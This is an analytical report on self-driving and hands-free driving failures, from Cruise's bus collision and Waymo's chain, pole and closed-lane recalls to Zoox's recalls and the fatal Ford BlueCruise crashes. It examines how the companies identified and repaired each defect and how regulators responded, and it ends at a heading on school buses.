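On March 23, 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated bus, which has two sections joined by a pivot. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the bus was pulling out of a stop ahead of the car, and the software detected both sections. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front one. The software predicted that the front section would keep moving forward and the rear section would follow it, but the bus was slowing down, and the car braked too late.

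Driving software needs to keep track of things its sensors can no longer detect, such as a child who has walked behind a parked van. Uber's software in Tempe retained too little information because it discarded a pedestrian's tracking history whenever it reclassified her. Cruise's software relied too heavily on retained information when it predicted the motion of the bus from a section its sensors could not detect, even though the section directly ahead was slowing down.

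Cruise had introduced the code responsible on January 12, 2023, and updated all 300 affected cars two days after the crash. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, called the problem exceptionally rare. The Robot Report quotes him as saying that Cruise's cars had driven more than a million driverless miles with no other collision related to the problem. But the code was only ten weeks old, so the cars may have driven most of those miles before it was introduced. Vogt did not use rarity as an excuse, and said Cruise did not expect its cars to hit the back of a city bus "under any conditions", according to Claims Journal (2023).

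Articulated buses are common in San Francisco, so Cruise must have expected its cars to meet them. It seems to have missed how its new code would behave when one section of a bus hid the other. Cruise reported no earlier collision of this kind, but a failed test of this situation before the January release, if one existed, would mean that Cruise had evidence of the problem.

### A pickup towed backwards

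On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards. The pickup's front wheels, now at the back, were at a sharp angle, so the pickup travelled off to one side instead of following the tow truck. The tow truck was driving along the centre turn lane, with the pickup partly in the lane to its right. A Waymo car came up behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

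According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), its software may have incorrectly predicted the motion of a vehicle towed in this way. Waymo did not publish the predicted path, but most vehicles move roughly in the direction they point, so the software may have predicted that the pickup would leave the lane. Waymo began updating its 444 affected cars on December 20 and finished on January 12.

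Waymo probably did not identify this condition before the crash, since no known earlier record describes a pickup at a persistent angle to its tow truck. A broader description, such as "a towed object that does not point the way it is moving", would have been easier to write in advance.

Towed objects may have remained a problem after the December update. In May 2024, someone posted a video of a Waymo car repeatedly leaving its lane while following a towed tree in Phoenix. NHTSA listed the incident in *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024) and asked in *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024) how Waymo's software accounts for normally stationary objects that appear to be moving. The tree may have exposed a different weakness, so the video does not prove that the update failed.

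### A utility pole

On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo car in Phoenix hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo wrote that such a collision required four conditions at once:

- The pole was within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard edge between it and the driveable surface.
- The perception software gave the pole a low "damage score".
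- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

Waymo did not define the damage score, which presumably estimates how much harm hitting an object would do. A car needs some such estimate to avoid braking for a plastic bag. If the score for a solid object is too low, the car can detect the object and still drive into it.

A failure needs four conditions at once, but an alley can produce several of them together, because its poles may stand directly beside the driving surface with no kerb and little else around. If each condition held in one case out of 20, independently of the others, all four would hold once in 160,000 cases. Suppose instead that in such alleys the map always lacks the edge and half the poles have nothing else nearby, while the other two conditions still hold one time in 20. All four would then hold once in 800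 cases.

This case is harder to classify. Waymo said one of its two remedies was to add the hard edge to the map near poles, as its specifications required. If those specifications predated the crash, Waymo had already identified poles in the road as a hazard, and its safeguard failed because the map did not meet them. The condition would then count as inadequately repaired. Waymo may still not have foreseen that its software would give a pole a low damage score. All 672 affected cars had the new software and map by June 6, sixteen days after the collision.

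### Chains and gates

Waymo's cars hit chains and gates for much longer. Waymo's *Report 30270-4363* (2022) describes one hitting a barrier in a Phoenix car park at 11 mph on December 4, 2022. The company reported the collision to NHTSA the next day. In March 2023, a car leaving a San Francisco car park at 2 mph hit a chain strung between a road sign and a temporary pole, and the tension pulled the sign down, according to Waymo's *Report 30270-5318* (2023).

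In November 2023, a car in Tempe hit a chain hanging across part of a car park, in clear weather at about ten in the morning. Waymo recorded in *Report 30270-6838* (2023) that the car was within its design domain, so the company could not argue that it had excluded such places from that domain. In April 2024, a car in Santa Monica hit another chain dividing a car park, at night and at 4 mph (Waymo, *Report 30270-7729*, 2024).

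NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo on May 13, 2024. *PE24016 Open Resume* (2024) covers 22 incidents, 17 of which were crashes, with no injuries. The incidents ranged from hitting parked vehicles to driving in opposing lanes. Ten days later, NHTSA added nine more incidents and told Waymo that several collisions had involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

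Waymo counted seven collisions with chains or gates among the incidents NHTSA cited, the latest on April 25, 2024. The company later told the agency about nine more that occurred between February 28 and December 11 of that year. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo wrote that it had "previously identified" these barriers as an area for improvement through its internal safety processes, and that software updates were already in progress when the investigation began.

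This statement is good evidence that Waymo knew about the condition by May 2024. It kept its cars on the road while it worked on a remedy, so it accepted the condition for a time. Waymo did not say when it first identified the problem, so it may have missed the condition until the Phoenix collision or accepted it from the start.

The filing groups at least two weaknesses, since Waymo attributed the collisions to how its software detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS responded to the detection". In January 2024, a car in Scottsdale tried to enter an apartment complex as an automatic gate was closing, and the gate hit the car's rear corner, according to Waymo's *Report 30270-7058* (2024). At 10 mph, a car of that size takes about a second to pass a gate, so it was a fraction of a second from getting through. In August, another car in Scottsdale slowed and steered away from a closing gate,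 so it had clearly detected the gate, but the gate still hit one of its sensors, according to Waymo's *Report 30270-8357* (2024). Better detection of thin objects would help with chains but would not make the car wait for a moving gate.

Waymo released its main update on November 7, 2024, and had installed it on every car by December 26. It did not file the recall, which covered 1,212 cars, until May 2025, more than four months after it had finished the repair.

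NHTSA closed the investigation on July 25, 2025, without further action. It cited the recalls for the pole and the barriers, and its analysis of the available data (Shepardson, 2025, *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*). By then it had found 367 reports of all kinds, including 109 crashes, one of which caused an injury (*Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*).

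Collisions continued after the update. In June 2025, two Waymo cars hit chains in Los Angeles car parks, one shortly after midnight and the other at about 2 a.m. Waymo's *Report 30270-11239* (2025) gives a speed of 7 mph for one collision, and *Report 30270-11193* (2025) gives 2 mph for the other. In July, a car stopped for a closed barrier arm and then drove into it, according to Waymo's *Report 30270-11467* (2025).

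Waymo had claimed only that the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions. That may be true, because the fleet had grown from 444 affected cars in the first recall to more than 1,500 by July 2025. If a fleet drives three times as far each month and has the same number of collisions, its collision rate has fallen by two-thirds. But Waymo did not publish the rate at which its cars hit barriers before and after the update, so nobody outside the company can tell how incomplete the repair was.

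### Zoox's recalls

Zoox had the opposite problem in April 2024, when two of its test cars braked hard without need and motorcycles ran into them from behind. One car had braked for a cyclist alongside, and the other had wrongly predicted a collision with a motorcycle passing between lanes. Both cars had safety drivers. Zoox told NHTSA that neither issue was a defect, because such situations were rare and the crashes minor. It filed a recall in March 2025 "in light of NHTSA's position". Zoox seems not to have identified the triggering condition before the crashes, but its account of what it did afterward includes little about what it knew beforehand.

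On April 8, 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a car in Las Vegas. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a car that edges out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stops. Above 40 mph, the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would keep coming, and plan its path accordingly. A planner working from a 70 per cent chance that the car will pull out has reason to prepare for both outcomes, but at 99 per cent it may plan for only one and leave the robotaxi no room when the car stops. Drivers edge out of driveways every day, so Zoox probably anticipated the situation but missed the software's overconfidence.

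A month later, an e-scooter rider in San Francisco hit a stopped Zoox robotaxi and fell beside it. The robotaxi began to move but did not touch the rider. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), a nearly stationary car could lose track of a person lying at certain places beside it. Cruise's October 2023 crash had shown the industry this danger 19 months earlier. Zoox had a separate system that detected impacts and alerted remote staff, which suggests it had thought about people on the ground. Its precautions were inadequate, but it is unclear whether the company had considered this particular gap.

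The evidence is firmer for Zoox's recall of December 2025. Between August 26 and December 5, the company identified 62 instances of its cars crossing a lane line unnecessarily at or near junctions. One cause was mislabelled double-parked vehicles. The software should go around a double-parked car but stay behind one waiting in a queue, and the two can look much alike. Other causes involved routing and attempts to avoid blocking a junction. Zoox wrote in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) that its first repair, an update on November 7, had addressed only some of the events. It released another update on December 19 and reported no collisions from the problem.

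On June 20, 2026, an empty Zoox car drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, where nobody had yet put out cones. The car braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, then reversed with help from remote staff. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox said its update would enhance the software's "existing capability" to detect heavy smoke, so it had identified smoke as a condition before the incident but had not dealt with it well enough. NHTSA had recently asked driverless car companies to improve how their cars respond in emergencies (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxi may be confused by smoke*).

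### The same software in every car

If one human driver in a hundred would misjudge the pickup in Phoenix, then after one driver has hit it, the next still has only about a one in a hundred chance of hitting it, because people make different mistakes. Waymo's cars ran the same software, so the first collision was a strong sign that another car approaching in the same way would also hit the pickup. A fleet can have the same average crash rate as human drivers even if its crashes are concentrated in a few conditions.

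The collisions can continue until every car has the update. Suppose a fleet drives 100,000 miles a day and has a collision under some condition once every million miles, or once every ten days on average. If the company needs 30 days after the first collision to update every car, it should expect three more, and the chance of at least one more is 95 per cent.

NHTSA reasoned similarly when it later investigated a Waymo car that had driven around a school bus. In *PE25013 Open Resume*, the agency noted that Waymo's software had driven more than 100 million miles and was adding about two million a week. Based on this and its discussions with Waymo, it concluded that similar incidents had likely happened before.

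The table below compares how long the companies took to update all the affected cars. The last column gives the number of events they had reported by the date they finished.

| Condition | First reported event | All cars updated | Days | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise: articulated bus | March 23, 2023 | March 25, 2023 | 2 | 1 |
| Waymo: towed pickup | December 11, 2023 | January 12, 2024 | 32 | 2 |
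| Waymo: utility pole | May 21, 2024 | June 6, 2024 | 16 | 1 |
| Waymo: chains and gates | December 4, 2022 | December 26, 2024 | 753 | 16 |
| Zoox: needless hard braking | April 24, 2024 | November 7, 2024 | 197 | 2 |
| Zoox: car edging out of a driveway | April 8, 2025 | April 17, 2025 | 9 | 1 |
| Zoox: person lying beside the car | May 8, 2025 | May 21, 2025 | 13 | 1 |
| Zoox: unnecessary lane crossings | August 26, 2025 | December 19, 2025 | 115 | At least 62 |
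| Zoox: heavy smoke | June 20, 2026 | July 15, 2026 | 25 | 1 |

A company can prevent repeat incidents by restricting its cars until a software fix is ready. Zoox paused all its driverless cars after the Las Vegas collision. Two days later it had confirmed that the problem arose only above 40 mph, so it resumed service in areas with lower maximum speeds and kept its cars off the faster Las Vegas routes. It paused them again for 13 days after the scooter incident. For the needless braking, it put interim measures in place the day after each crash.

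Waymo did not pause its service after the pickup collisions. A pause would have cost it more than it cost Zoox, whose robotaxis were still test vehicles, and would have prevented few collisions if the configuration was as rare as Waymo believed. No company could have rewritten its software in the minutes between the two collisions, but Waymo might have sent other cars around that stretch of road if its staff learned of the first collision in time.

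For hazards that stay in one place, a map update can help sooner than a software update. Waymo began correcting its map on the day of the pole collision, eight days before it began updating the software. In May 2025, the underside of a Waymo car hit a raised gate track in a car park in Chandler, Arizona, according to Waymo's *Report 30270-10863* (2025). The same thing happened in Chandler in June, also in the morning and to a car heading east, according to Waymo's *Report 30270-11174* (2025). The published reports don't give the exact locations. If both cars hit the same track, Waymo could have prevented the second collision by marking the track on its map after the first.

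Shared software also lets a company fix a fault across its whole fleet. A human driver who hits a chain may watch for chains afterwards, but other drivers don't learn from that driver's mistake. Cruise's update changed how all its cars responded to articulated buses within two days.

### Waymo's defence

Waymo argued that the pickup collisions were minor and that its cars were exceptionally unlikely to meet another vehicle towed in that way. In *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), it added that neither car was carrying passengers and that it had developed, tested and begun to install a remedy within nine days. It also cited a lower overall crash rate than that of human drivers. This is a strong defence for the pickup collisions, because trucks are rarely towed at such an angle and the company acted quickly afterwards.

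Chains and gates are common in car parks and apartment complexes, so the argument that the objects were rare is much weaker for them. Waymo's cars hit 16 of them in about two years, and the company took more than two years from the first collision to fix the problem. Thin chains are hard for lidar to detect, which may explain the delay, but Waymo did not give its reasons in the filing.

Low speed is a better defence, since the chain collisions with published speeds happened at 2 to 7 mph. None of the 16 collisions injured anyone, which is encouraging but limited evidence. If one collision in six caused an injury, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 16. The true risk is probably much lower at walking pace. Still, the chain in San Francisco brought down a road sign, which could have hit someone, and NHTSA noted that a number of the incidents it was investigating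 had happened near pedestrians or other road users.

The minor damage would also understate the risk if the same weakness applied to more dangerous objects, such as a fallen power line. Waymo had the sensor data to find out but did not address the question in its filing.

Waymo could also have reduced collisions by keeping its cars out of car parks that had chains or automatic gates until the November release was ready. Passengers would have had to walk to the street, which is inconvenient and carries some risk, especially at night. No such restriction appears in the filing.

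## Stopped vehicles and Ford's hands-free system, 2024–2026

Ford restricted the hands-free mode of BlueCruise, its Level 2 system, to highways without cross traffic, but vehicles still stop in the lanes of those highways. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stopped vehicles at more than 70 mph, eight days apart. The crashes killed three people.

### San Antonio and Philadelphia

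At 9:48 p.m. on February 24, 2024, a Mach-E travelling in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, hit a stationary Honda CR-V at 74.7 mph, killing the Honda's driver. The speed limit was 70 mph. The NTSB could not determine why the Honda had stopped, but its driver's blood alcohol was about four times the legal limit. The road was straight and lit, and some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. An attentive driver would have had a clear view of the Honda for about 12 seconds.

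At 3:16 a.m. on March 3, another Mach-E was travelling at 72.4 mph through a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, where the limit was 45 mph. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Mach-E hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the cars, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out.

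In both crashes, neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered away. Another car had swerved around the stopped vehicle shortly before each crash. Much the same happened in Culver City in 2018, before a Tesla on Autopilot hit a fire truck.

| | Culver City | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About 31 mph | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
| Car ahead moved aside | 3 to 4 seconds before impact | 5 to 15 seconds before, by its driver's estimate | At least 2 seconds before |
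| First recorded detection of the stopped vehicle | 0.49 seconds before impact | No recording | 0.4 seconds before impact |
| Automatic emergency braking | Did not activate | Did not activate | Did not activate |

The San Antonio crash fits the pattern least well. The NTSB ruled out a cut-out because the other car was too far ahead to hide the Honda from the Ford. This suggests that the system could fail to respond to a stopped vehicle even when nothing blocked its view. In Philadelphia, the Ford's main recorder kept only two seconds of data from before the crash, too little to show whether the car ahead, a Hyundai Genesis, had hidden the Elantra until late.

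The Philadelphia recording shows which vehicle the software treated as the one ahead. Two seconds before impact, it was the Genesis, which was 71 metres away and already in the next lane. The software did not register the Elantra, which was closer, at about 64 metres. It then recorded no vehicle ahead for about a second, until it registered the Elantra 15 metres away.

### Why the cruise control did not slow down

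Above 65 mph, the Mach-E's cruise control ignores any vehicle that its sensors have never classified as moving. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) gives the threshold as 62 mph, but both cars were traveling well above 65 mph.

Ford told the NTSB that it made this choice to avoid false alarms from signs and bridges. It also said that the sensors are more likely to select the wrong target at long range, and that higher speeds require longer range. A car braking at a moderate 0.3 g needs about 69 metres to stop from 45 mph, 143 metres from 65 mph and 191 metres from 75 mph, so the cruise control would have to recognise a stopped car at least that far away to stop for it smoothly.

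### How rare obstacles produce false alarms

Even an accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms if real obstacles are rare enough. As an invented example, suppose the sensors detect a million stationary objects, ten of which are vehicles stopped in the lane. The software recognises 99 per cent of stopped vehicles and mistakes one harmless object in a thousand for a stopped vehicle. It will brake for nearly all ten vehicles, but also for about 1,000 harmless objects such as signs and bridges, so only about 1 per cent of its braking will be for a stopped vehicle.

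Let p be the share of objects that are stopped vehicles, s the share of those vehicles that the software recognises, and f the share of harmless objects it mistakes for vehicles. The share of braking with a real cause is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f). Because p is tiny, f must be about as small for even half of the braking to have a real cause.

A developer can reduce false alarms by requiring more certainty before the car brakes. Suppose a higher threshold cuts the false alarm rate to one in 100,000, but the software then recognises only 60 per cent of stopped vehicles. The car brakes needlessly ten times instead of 1,000, but fails to slow for four of the ten stopped vehicles. Ford's cruise control is an extreme case above 65 mph. It avoids all needless braking for stationary objects, but does not brake for any stopped vehicle that it has not detected moving.

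With the lower threshold, the car brakes needlessly about 100 times for each stopped vehicle it recognises. If nobody else could prevent the crash, the lower threshold would be worthwhile as long as hitting a stopped vehicle did more than 100 times as much harm as braking needlessly once. That seems likely at highway speed, since most needless braking injures nobody.

But Ford also relied on drivers to avoid stopped vehicles. If they avoid 98 per cent of those the software ignores, only one in 50 leads to a crash. A crash would then have to do about 5,000 times as much harm as one instance of needless braking to justify the lower threshold. The case for ignoring stopped vehicles therefore depends on how strong the evidence is that drivers are watching the road.

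Ford told the NTSB that its algorithms balance these risks and that its approach is consistent with the rest of the industry. It described the balance without giving error rates, so outsiders cannot check it. Ford may also have had trouble checking it, because a company can easily learn about needless braking from owners' complaints but may never learn that a driver had to brake for a car the software ignored.

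Ford was slow to learn of even the fatal crashes. It found out about the San Antonio crash on March 8, from a post on an owners' forum, after the Philadelphia crash had already happened. It learned of the Philadelphia crash on April 4, from the NTSB.

### The limits of emergency braking

Ford's automatic emergency braking stays on at 65 mph, but it needs much stronger evidence before it brakes. The Mach-E combines camera and radar data and rates its confidence in each detection from 0 to 5, and only a 5 allows emergency braking. In Philadelphia, the confidence rating for the Elantra was 0. The camera had not identified a threat, so the NTSB thought the late detection probably came from radar alone.

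The collision warning has a lower threshold, and the software requested a warning in the last 0.2 seconds before the crash. Investigators could not tell whether the car gave it, but it would have come too late to help.

The recording also suggests that removing the 65 mph rule alone would not have prevented the Philadelphia crash. During the two recorded seconds, the system identified no stationary vehicle until 0.4 seconds before impact. Braking at 0.3 g from then on would have slowed the car by less than 3 mph. In San Antonio, the module that should have recorded detections saved nothing from the crash, so it is unclear whether the car detected the Honda and did not respond to it or never detected it.

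The NTSB compared the crashes with the tests in use when Ford built the cars, but did not test whether sensors of this generation could have recognised the stopped vehicles. NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety tested emergency braking for a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 25 mph, and Euro NCAP up to about 50 mph. The Mach-E did well in all three programmes. But a car needs nine times the distance to brake from 75 mph as from 25 mph, so a good score was weak evidence about highway driving. The NTSB concluded that both crashes were probably beyond the capabilities of the Ford systems, although the systems would have been more likely to help in Philadelphia if the car had been travelling at 45 mph.

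### How Ford monitored the driver

BlueCruise's eye-tracking camera system first alerts the driver after they look away from the road for five continuous seconds. A glance back as short as 0.2 seconds normally restarts the count.

The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds, he looked at the central screen for four seconds and at the road for one second, in three glances of 0.4 seconds or less each. The system rated him as attentive. Drivers may miss hazards in such short glances. In an experiment the NTSB cites, people who saw each road scene briefly missed sudden, obvious hazards in 57 per cent of trials when only 1 per cent of scenes contained a hazard.

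Under Euro NCAP's current protocol, a driver counts as distracted when repeated glances away from the road total ten seconds within a 30-second period, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. None of the Ford driver's last three glances at the road would have reset it. Still, another alert might not have saved the Honda's driver, because the Ford had already alerted its driver 29 and 8 seconds before the crash.

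In Philadelphia, the camera system recorded the driver's eyes as on the windscreen for the last five seconds before the crash. An image from two seconds before the crash shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators put a phone in the same position in another Mach-E and asked a man to look at it, the system consistently classified his gaze as on the windscreen. The driver was also drunk, with an estimated blood alcohol of 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre against a legal limit of 0.08. Ford had not designed the camera system to detect impairment.

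### Speed, work zones and optional braking

Ford offered a version of cruise control that reads speed limits from signs and maps, but BlueCruise worked without it. Drivers who used this feature could still set a speed up to 20 mph over the limit. The Philadelphia car was going 27 mph over, so the NTSB inferred that the feature was off. At its most permissive setting, the feature would have held the car to 65 mph.

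Hands-free mode stayed available in work zones unless another condition, such as a closed or too-narrow lane, disabled it. BlueCruise also did not lower its maximum speed or monitor the driver more strictly there. The NTSB criticised this handling of work zones and Ford's decision to let drivers turn off emergency braking while using BlueCruise. The NTSB (2026) attributed the second problem to the lack of federal performance standards. The option to turn off emergency braking did not cause either crash, because the braking system was on in both cars.

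Ford let drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 80 mph, but above 65 mph the cruise control would not slow for a stopped vehicle. The company could have capped hands-free mode at 65 mph, but that might have left its cars slower than the surrounding traffic on a highway with a 70 mph limit. It could also have required drivers to hold the wheel above 65 mph. That would not have slowed them down, but a driver can hold the wheel and still look at a screen.

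### Who was responsible

The NTSB found that the probable cause of both crashes was the drivers' failure to respond. It attributed the San Antonio driver's failure to distraction, overreliance on the automation and disengagement from driving. It said the inability of Ford's system to detect and respond to the Honda contributed to that crash, as did the Honda's position in the lane.

The NTSB attributed the Philadelphia crash to the driver's alcohol impairment, possibly made worse by cannabis, and to distraction and misuse of the system. It listed two contributing factors, the driver's speed and Ford's failure to integrate its speed-limiting feature properly with BlueCruise. It did not list the failure to detect the Elantra as a cause or contributing factor.

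It recommended that Ford improve driver monitoring in new vehicles, keep emergency braking on during BlueCruise and allow less speeding. It did not ask Ford to make cruise control respond to stopped vehicles when the car is traveling above 65 mph, but it did ask the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that would include maximum speeds for Level 2 systems based on what they can do.

In *Safety board recommends changes to Ford BlueCruise after fatal crashes*, Noble quotes a Ford spokesperson as saying that the NTSB found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that alcohol was a key factor. BlueCruise could still have had a functional insufficiency without such defects or failures. The point about alcohol applies better to the Philadelphia crash than to the one in San Antonio, where police found no sign that the Ford driver had been drinking.

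Ford also said that the functioning of emergency braking and speed-limiting cruise control was not a factor in either crash. That is hard to reconcile with the NTSB's finding that emergency braking was part of the system that failed to respond in San Antonio. According to Noble, drivers can use BlueCruise version 1.4 or later only with emergency braking enabled. The crash cars had version 1.0, but emergency braking was on in both, so this requirement would not have helped.

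### NHTSA's investigation

NHTSA opened its own investigation in April 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in January 2025. It covers about 129,000 Mach-Es from the 2021 to 2024 model years. NHTSA found four more crashes in which a Ford hit a stopped or slow vehicle, or another stationary object, in its lane. Two involved Mach-Es with BlueCruise, and two involved other models with Ford's hands-on system.

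The agency also reviewed 2,004 non-crash reports from Ford owners and other sources. In some, owners described cruise control unexpectedly failing to slow for a stopped or slow vehicle, so that they had to brake hard or emergency braking intervened. These reports include cases in which braking prevented a crash, which NHTSA's sample of Autopilot crashes did not. They can't show how often drivers brake in time, because most who do probably never report it.

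The investigation was still open at the beginning of April 2026. NHTSA's 18-month target for completing it fell in July.

### The federal emergency-braking rule

In May 2024, two months after the Philadelphia crash, NHTSA issued a rule requiring automatic emergency braking on all new light vehicles. The system must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, including a stationary one, at speeds up to 62 mph. It must also brake at speeds up to about 90 mph, but above 62 mph the rule does not specify how much the braking must reduce the impact. The requirements also apply at night.

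The benefit at the speed of the San Antonio crash would depend on when the car started braking. The NTSB calculated that a car braking at 1 g from 62 mph must start 146 feet before a stopped vehicle to avoid it. A car travelling at 74 mph that started braking at the same point would hit the vehicle at about 39 mph. In a study of US crashes that the NTSB cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision was about 76 per cent at 74 mph and below 1 per cent at 39 mph. But a system that started braking much later could also meet the rule.

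Carmakers asked NHTSA to reconsider its automatic emergency braking rule. NHTSA clarified the requirements for warning signals and corrected a pedestrian test, but denied other requests, in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the industry's main trade group called the decision "disastrous". Its president said the rule would frustrate drivers, raise prices and do little for safety. NHTSA had estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year.

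The group challenged the rule in a federal appeals court in January 2025, and the court paused the case the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule. In March 2026, the Department of Transportation told the court it was drafting a proposal to give carmakers two more years. According to Harris and colleagues, the deadline for most carmakers was still September 2029 as of April 22, 2026.

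### An accepted condition

Ford knew about this condition and accepted it. The company explained the 65 mph rule to investigators only after the crashes, but both vehicles were running their factory-installed software, so Ford had chosen the rule before it sold the cars.

Ford had a reasonable argument for accepting the condition in its cruise control, because false alarms are dangerous and a standard exempted stationary vehicles. Euro NCAP now tests cruise control against a stationary vehicle at up to about 81 mph, but it began such tests only in 2024, so they are weak evidence of what Ford could have achieved in a 2022 car.

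The argument for allowing hands-free driving at those speeds is weaker. Ford was relying on drivers to notice what the cruise control ignored, but its monitoring counted a 0.2-second glance as attention. The safety benefit that might justify the risk is also doubtful. In a 2024 study cited by the NTSB, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared Nissan and BMW cars with and without partial automation and found no lower crash rate with it. Those were older systems from other companies, so the result may not apply to BlueCruise. But if BlueCruise is also mainly a convenience, Ford accepted a risk to people in stopped cars for a benefit that went mostly to its customers.

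## Closed lanes, floodwater and school buses after software repairs, 2025–2026

Unlike Ford, which designed its cruise control to ignore certain stopped vehicles at high speed, Waymo tried to correct three dangerous behaviours in its driverless cars in 2025 and 2026. It usually acted within days or weeks, but its cars kept entering closed freeway lanes after one recall and passing stopped school buses after another. To keep the cars out of floodwater, Waymo restricted where and when they could drive, but its recall filing contained no permanent repair.

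### Closed freeway lanes in Phoenix and the Bay Area

On April 11, 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign and into a freeway construction zone. Five more did so on April 19. The closures were planned, so information about them existed before the cars set out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that the cars did not recognise the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes, including "improved awareness and response to freeway closures".

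On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes with active construction. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a couple whose robotaxi sped through a construction zone that month with police in pursuit. Waymo said its software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

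A car can enter a closed lane because its software fails to recognise the closure with enough confidence or because the developer set the penalty for entering too low. Driving software often chooses a path by giving each option a penalty and taking the lowest. Suppose the penalty is 80 for staying near a hazard in the car's own lane and 100 for entering a closed lane. The car then stays in its lane. But if the software puts the probability that cones close the next lane at only 60 per cent, the expected penalty for entering drops to 60, and the car drives between them. It would do the same if that probability were 100 per cent but the developer had set the penalty at 60. Better cone recognition would correct only the first error.

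Waymo took its cars off freeways again on May 19 and decided on a recall on June 8. In its first filing, on June 17, the company described the remedy only in general terms. The amended filing of July 2 lists three software changes. The new software would recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car when it might be inside one. The last change limits the harm if the other two fail. Waymo also changed how it handled planned closures and let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one.

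Waymo began installing the software on June 16, resumed freeway service on June 25 and finished the installation on June 29. It may have kept cars without the update off freeways during those last four days, but the filing includes nothing about this.

### The autumn entries and California's ban

Waymo cars began entering closed lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane events between October 1 and November 6. On November 5, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo released an update on November 6 to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (recall notice, quoted by Wilkins). Three days later, three more cars entered coned-off lanes.

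Also on November 6, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to get past police vehicles running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. The car briefly drove onto the shoulder.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order covers the company's permits for both public service and driverless testing. The DMV told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the November incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" in response to the May 18 incidents.

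Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other freeway markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but continued testing there with trained specialists at the wheel. Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The agency has not set a date for a decision.

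On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls. Recall 26E-086 concerns closed freeway lanes, and its interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the second recall, which covers people directing traffic by hand, followed a collision. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily hid the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software for that problem on November 6.

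| Date in 2026 | Place | Entries into closed lanes | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Phoenix | 6 | Temporary restrictions and operational changes |
| May 18 | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Freeway pause, recall and new software |
| October 1 to November 6 | Includes Burlingame | 8 | Software update on November 6 |
| November 9 | Not published | 3 | Freeway pause and second recall |

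The total is 24, but some press accounts give 11, the number since October 1, and others give more than a dozen, the number from the spring. The three cars near Burlingame are probably among the eight, since November 5 falls within the period that count covers. It is unclear whether Waymo counted the car at the traffic break. The gap between June 25 and October 1 may mean that the June repair worked for three months, or only that Waymo's list starts in October.

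The recall figures count all cars that had the software, whether or not they entered a closed lane. The June recall covered 3,871 fifth-generation cars capable of driverless freeway trips. Each November recall covered 4,488 fifth- and sixth-generation cars, according to Rivers. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gives 3,871 for November, probably repeating the June figure.

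Koopman and Fratrik's 2019 list included construction zones, and Waymo had 13 entries to learn from by June. Waymo had therefore not adequately repaired the condition by November, even if it had missed some form of it before April. More freeway driving could account for some of the new entries, but Waymo has not published the mileage.

### School buses and the August 2025 release

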